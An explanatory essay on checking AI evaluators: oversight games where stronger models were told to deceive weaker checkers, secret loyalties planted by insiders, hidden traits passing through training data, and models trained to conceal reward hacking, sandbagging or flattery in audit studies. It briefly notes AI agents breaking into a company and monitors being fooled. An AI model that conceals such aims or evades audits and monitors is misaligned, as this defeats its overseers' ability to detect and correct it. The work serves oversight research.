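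The percentages apply only when the stronger system is an opponent, because the researchers instructed the Houdinis to misbehave. They don't show that nine out of ten present evaluators are failing. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. The researchers ran single checks and used the results to calculate how chains of checks would perform, assuming that one check didn't affect the next. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% seems to come from extending the trend beyond the models tested.

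The estimates count against the hope that a ruler can start with a modest evaluator he trusts and safely work up to one as strong as he likes, because the chance of success in these games generally fell as the gap in strength grew.

### What a new evaluator inherits

A flaw can also pass from one evaluator to the next through training, even if nobody is trying to hide it. For example, an evaluator trained on the verdicts of a lenient one will be lenient too.

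Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a preference to another through data that doesn't mention it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Someone reading the numbers would not have detected the preference. Broadly harmful behaviour could spread in the same way.

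The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. The explanation is roughly that two copies of a model start with the same weights, so training one to imitate the other, even on something irrelevant, moves its weights towards the other's and transfers unrelated traits too. An evaluator with a hidden preference for one supplier might conceivably pass it on to a new model through verdicts on cases that had nothing to do with that supplier. Cloud and colleagues didn't test that. They studied simple preferences and general bad behaviour in a controlled setting, and a complicated loyalty might not transfer, especially if the new model also learned from plenty of other data.

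The minister could guard against this by changing the base model as well as the contractors. She could also bar the old evaluator from writing training data for the new one. Chen and colleagues similarly banned their agents from training a model on their own output or that of a stronger model.

Fresh human labels help too, and some arithmetic shows how much. Suppose the first evaluator favours a supplier by 5 points, and each later one learns from a mixture of the previous evaluator's verdicts and new, unbiased human labels. If the bias shrinks in proportion to the share f of new labels, then after n generations it is:

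5 × (1 − f)ⁿ

The supplier keeps its 5-point advantage as long as no new labels are added. If 20% of the labels used to train each new evaluator are new, the advantage falls to 4 points in the next evaluator and to about half a point after ten. Real training may not follow this simple average. But the minister can reduce the first builders' influence only by finding people to label new drafts, and she then has to trust those people.

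### The people who remain

One researcher who studies secret loyalties expects senior executives and technical leads to be among the last people AI replaces at AI companies.

Anthropic's index fits this expectation, since a person supervises the work even where Claude leads it. Speeding up part of a job also leaves the rest as the bottleneck, a principle known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web says Anthropic has run into this with code review. If AI did 95% of the work of ten builders, the remainder would take half of one person's time, probably spent choosing the tests and approving the results.

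It isn't obvious that technical leads' skill makes them hard to replace. In Chen's study, a researcher's idea of where to start made no difference to the agents' results. The leads may keep their jobs mainly because they have the authority to approve work, and a ruler could take that authority back and instruct the AI himself. The leads could then no longer bargain with him, but he would be approving work that he understood even less than they did.

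The leads may not understand it very well either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A colleague of his said staff had little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had written.

Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work, such as a change to the way a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. Between them, they would need a deep understanding of the design and of how the code behaves, and a good grasp of the results, but they would not be expected to explain what goes on inside the model. If they failed, work on that part would stop until they fixed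 the problem. A team that kept failing would lose the right to release anything.

The proposal is untested, and as far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no AI developer has published a commitment to anything like it. It should be good at finding a general decline in how well a team understands its work. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89% chance of including at least one piece it doesn't understand, but only a 1% chance of including a particular change among 1,000. Even if the auditor picked that change, an engineer who had planted a bias in it would probably pass easily, because he would understand it better than anyone.

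Comprehension audits would also deliberately slow the removal of human builders by forcing a company to keep enough people who know how its systems work. A democratic government may consider that worth the expense. A ruler who wants to get rid of his builders would see it as spending money to keep them, and he would also have to trust the auditor.

If the ruler goes ahead without the people who built his evaluators, they will probably lose their bargaining power some time before they lose their influence. An engineer who left years ago can't demand a pay rise or refuse an order, but the evaluators may still be applying his idea of a sound draft or a loyal officer. If that engineer made an honest mistake, he is no longer there to recognise it. The ruler can keep replacing old judgements with new ones, but he needs people to supply them. If he stops, he will depend on the earliest builders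 for as long as he uses what they built, and he won't be able to ask them what they meant.

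## Can an evaluator be checked without trusting its builders?

A minister can test an evaluator even if the engineer who built it left years ago and can't be questioned. Her officials can redo a sample of its work. She can also buy a second evaluator from another supplier, hire people to search the first one for hidden aims, or closely monitor how the builders change it. She then has to trust whoever does the checking instead of the builders.

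### What a check has to find

Most faults in an evaluator are probably accidents, but the hardest to find are those that somebody planted and wants to hide. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal AI system as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. An evaluator that is lenient toward one supplier because it learned from sloppy labels isn't secretly loyal, and neither is one whose published criteria favor local firms.

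The researchers classify secret loyalties by how often they come into play and how much freedom the AI system has in acting on them. At one extreme, an evaluator would do one fixed favour in one narrow situation. At the other, it would search every case for a chance to help its beneficiary and decide for itself how. Experimenters have built narrow versions, but no one knows whether current methods can produce the broad kind.

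An insider could plant a loyalty in a model without breaking in. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that insiders have legitimate access to training systems and know how they work, although each is limited to what one person can reach and risks prosecution. People with this access can also compromise the monitors that watch other models, so a clean report from a company's monitor is only as trustworthy as the staff who built the monitor.

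### Having officials redo some of the work

Suppose officials pick n of the evaluator's verdicts at random, judge those cases themselves and find no errors. If the evaluator's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once p is higher than about:

3 / n

After 300 clean cases, the officials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the evaluator is wrong less than 1% of the time.

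That is good evidence against carelessness, but it could easily miss a planted favour. If the evaluator wrongly passes one draft in 10,000, the chance that 300 random cases include such a draft is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 3%. Officials would need to check about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At ten minutes each, that would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work. If a ruler has 30,000 agents that each finish one piece of work an hour, the same rate produces three slanted verdicts an hour, or about 26,000 a year.

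Officials are much more likely to detect a favour if they guess who benefits. Suppose the evaluator judges a million drafts a year and wrongly passes 100 of them, all from one small supplier that submitted 500. A fifth of that supplier's drafts are affected, so a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one wrongly passed draft. If the ministry had 200 suppliers, officials could check 20 drafts from each, or 4,000 in all. But they would probably miss a favour that depended on something else, such as the claimant's home town.

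The officials should draw the sample themselves, after the evaluator has given its verdicts. A contractor who knew in advance which 300 cases the officials would read could pass the check by being honest about only those cases.

This arithmetic also assumes that officials notice every error in the cases they check. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 300 cases rules out error rates above 2% instead of 1%. People who know what an AI system has concluded may be less likely to notice that it is wrong.

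Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this on questions most people couldn't answer from their own knowledge. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question.

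GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, the participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. The same thing happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy. A ministry might make a similar mistake by asking its contractors to write the guide that officials use to spot-check the contractors' work.

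In an earlier experiment, 192 people could question a chatbot about its answers. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, but no better overall.

In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that these results cover only simple methods and are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. The AI models were also from 2023. Still, the findings suggest hiding the evaluator's verdict and reasons until the official has written down her own. She would then at least not be copying the evaluator's mistakes, but she might not be more accurate. Ten people who answered the 48 questions without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time on average, though two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment.

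### Buying a second evaluator

Programmers have long known that a tool can hide its own faults from the people who inspect it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson described how this could happen with a compiler, the program that turns source code into a file a computer can run. His compiler added a secret entrance when it translated the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone reading the compiler's own source code would have found this trick, so he added a second one that put both tricks back in whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, leaving no trace of them there. Thompson suggested that "perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

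Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that requires less trust. Suppose a company supplies a compiler together with its source code. The tester first translates that source code with a different compiler, written by other people. The resulting compiler should behave as the source code specifies, even if its file looks different from the company's. The tester then uses this new compiler to translate the same source code. If the company's compiler has not been tampered with and originally translated its own source code, the second result should match it bit for bit.

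The test works even if the other compiler has faults. It would miss Thompson's trick only if somebody had planted a matching trick in both compilers, which is harder if people who don't know each other wrote them.

An AI evaluator can't go through the same test because it has no source code that spells out its behaviour. The program that trains it may be short and harmless, but its behaviour comes from the training data and is stored in billions of numbers. Suppose the ministry gave its labelled drafts to a second company, which trained its own model on them. The two sets of numbers wouldn't match. The models would also disagree about some drafts even if everyone had been honest, so a mismatch would prove little. If the labels were slanted, both models would probably learn the slant and agree with each other.

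Wheeler's broader idea still applies, because a saboteur would have to compromise two separate suppliers. One researcher argues that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across AI companies, since each exists only where somebody managed to plant it. A government that suspected one company's model could therefore have models from two other companies check that model's work. The researcher says this would fail if one person had planted loyalties at every company, or if one company had pulled so far ahead that no rival's model could check its own. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

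Honest mistakes are a different matter. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, besides the bias of judges towards models that resemble them. If two evaluators each miss a fraction m of unsound drafts, and c is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same unsound draft is:

m² + c × m × (1 − m)

If each evaluator misses 10% of unsound drafts (m = 10%), 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, and 5.5% do when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the second evaluator catches 45% of the unsound drafts the first one missed.

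The minister also has to decide what happens when the two evaluators disagree. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drafts are unsound. Each evaluator misses 10% of the unsound drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, independently of the other.

| Rule | Unsound drafts signed | Sound drafts refused | Drafts officials must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one evaluator | 50 | 475 | 0 |
| Sign if either evaluator passes the draft | 95 | 24 | 0 |
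| Sign only if both pass it | 5 | 926 | 0 |
| Let an official who makes no mistakes settle disagreements | 5 | 24 | About 990 |

A second evaluator can therefore make things worse. If the minister signs every draft that either evaluator passes, she signs nearly twice as many unsound drafts as she would with only one. Having an official review the disputed drafts works best in theory, but about nine in ten of those drafts are sound, and an official who finds one false alarm after another may start approving everything. The minister could buy a third evaluator to break ties, but its builder would then decide about 990 cases. If she lets the first contractor choose the rule for handling disagreements, he can undo much of the benefit of hiring the second.

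### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Spot checks and second opinions test an evaluator's verdicts, while an audit examines the model itself to find out what it is disposed to do. Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting an aim in a model and testing whether people who don't know about it can find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test with four teams in 2025. They had trained the model to conceal its hidden aim, a form of reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another 2025 test, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, being able to message the models wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. The ministry's auditors would have only that level of access unless the company that rents out the model agreed to give them more.

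Human teams are expensive and can do the exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each model not to disclose its behaviour. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gave Anthropic's researchers only praise but treated everyone else normally. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

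| What the agent could use | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus results from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a way of pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI model that wrote many varied texts for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |

Extra information sometimes hindered the agent. When it had Petri's results, it tended to follow them up instead of exploring for itself. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. Tools that examined the model's internals helped somewhat with the easiest models, but made the agent slightly less successful with the models trained most strongly not to confess.

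The right tool could make a large difference, though. The agent rarely discovered that a model was flattering Anthropic's staff until it had a tool for making the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the flattery. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one such model and 14 of 16 of another.

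Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of the hardest. An auditor doesn't know which type she has been given, so if she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or is just hard to investigate.

These figures may be too low for today's best auditors, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They may also be too high, because narrow training of this kind can leave traces that are easier to find than the traces of a flaw that developed gradually. And since the agent is allowed ten guesses, the minister would still have to work out which one, if any, is right.

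*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a 2026 experiment in which auditors who could only send messages failed to tell models with a narrow secret loyalty from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors had a rough description of the loyalty.

The weakness of a secret loyalty is that it has to favour somebody. The same researchers recommend listing likely beneficiaries and testing each against matched controls. The ministry could do this without access to the model's internals. Officials would take 1,000 old drafts that mention one supplier, replace its name with a rival's and run both versions through the evaluator. If the evaluator favours neither supplier, it should pass about the same number of drafts in each version. This wouldn't catch favouritism that depends on something the officials haven't thought to change, or a model that behaves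 better when its input looks like a test.

### Watching the builders instead

A minister who can't be sure of finding a planted bias can still make one harder to plant by requiring two people to approve every change. As the earlier example showed, this helps a great deal, but only if the second person decides independently. Forethought describes a chief executive who has replaced his employees with AI systems loyal to him. He could have them make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors, without any human knowing. If one of his AI systems also gave the second approval, the company would get no protection from the rule even though it had followed it.

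*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that strict rules for access to training should bind executives too. Executives have more power than junior engineers to get a colleague's approval, so the rules are most needed for them, even if an executive who wants an urgent change may find them irritating.

The minister can use records to check whether her evaluator has changed. A computer can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from a file, and changing one letter of the prompt produces a completely different fingerprint. If the ministry stored the current fingerprint with each verdict, on a machine the contractors couldn't edit, she could see whether the prompt had changed between verdicts. She couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether the original prompt was fair. For the rented model, the ministry would also have to rely on the company to report the fingerprint of the version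 it was actually running.

With reproducible training, the builder keeps the data, code and settings so that another team can repeat the work. If the second team gets the same model, nobody slipped in an unrecorded step. This could work well for a small evaluator trained on 5,000 labelled drafts, because repeating the training might take an afternoon. For the largest models it would be extremely expensive, and the two results would probably differ slightly even if everyone were honest. The second team would also reproduce any slant in the labels, so somebody still has to read them.

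### Auditors that the companies choose

The ministry can't impose such rules on the company that trained its model, so it depends on outsiders who can get access. AEF-1, a standard published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an outside assessment of an AI system. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, assessors must at least be free to send the model any questions they like, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they study, how they study it and how they present the results. The standard helps readers judge a completed assessment, but it can't secure access for an assessor.

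Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. It cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a problem that arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, including whether its monitors cover every AI system in use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself. Still, an assessor who sees only the finished model can't judge the monitors or reward models behind it.

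In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in independent assessors with employee-level access, whom the companies call "embedded evaluators", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that commits them to independent outside auditors. The pledges and the accord are voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

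Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

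Other assessors get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels, and assessors at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, started at that level.

Anthropic says that assessors shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it will pay directly for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter cited by Tom's Guide, a group of assessors argued that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it. METR is much easier to defend on this point because it takes no money from AI companies.

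On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hopes it will be a first step.

Anthropic's terms allow METR to report on the company's practices as well as its models. This should let METR examine the AI evaluators that Anthropic uses internally, and a METR researcher has already shown that people could fool the company's monitors. But METR won't read the ministry's prompt or ask what the two contractors meant by "well supported by the evidence". The minister needs her own audit for that. She could write the conditions of AEF-1 into the next contract, since the contractors will have a reason to accept them before she signs.

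### When another group of checkers helps

The minister now relies on officials for samples, on a second builder for another opinion, and on auditors to search the model. The auditors may rely on an AI tool built by someone else. In the AuditBench study, the investigating agent was an Anthropic model, so it would be a questionable choice for deciding whether Anthropic's models favour Anthropic. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test.

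Adding people can still spread power if any one of them can expose a problem. Suppose a contractor, a rival builder and an auditor each have a 20% chance of keeping quiet about a slanted evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that all three keep quiet is 0.8%. If they all depend on one official for their next contract and do as he says, that chance could be as high as 20%, no matter how many people are added.

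Auditors should also be able to read everything but change nothing, because an auditor who can edit the criteria might introduce a slant as well as report one.

It also matters who receives the checkers' reports. If every checker reports only to the minister, she is well protected against her contractors, but a claimant isn't protected against her. She could order the slant herself and suppress the auditor's objection. A ruler would probably welcome such checks, since they would help him control his builders without limiting what he can do. Limiting the ruler as well requires at least one checker who can go to a court, a parliament or the press, and whom he cannot dismiss for doing so.

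For now, few people can do this work. METR has a small staff and does assessments for both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it overlooks a certain kind of flaw at one company, it may well overlook the same kind at the other.
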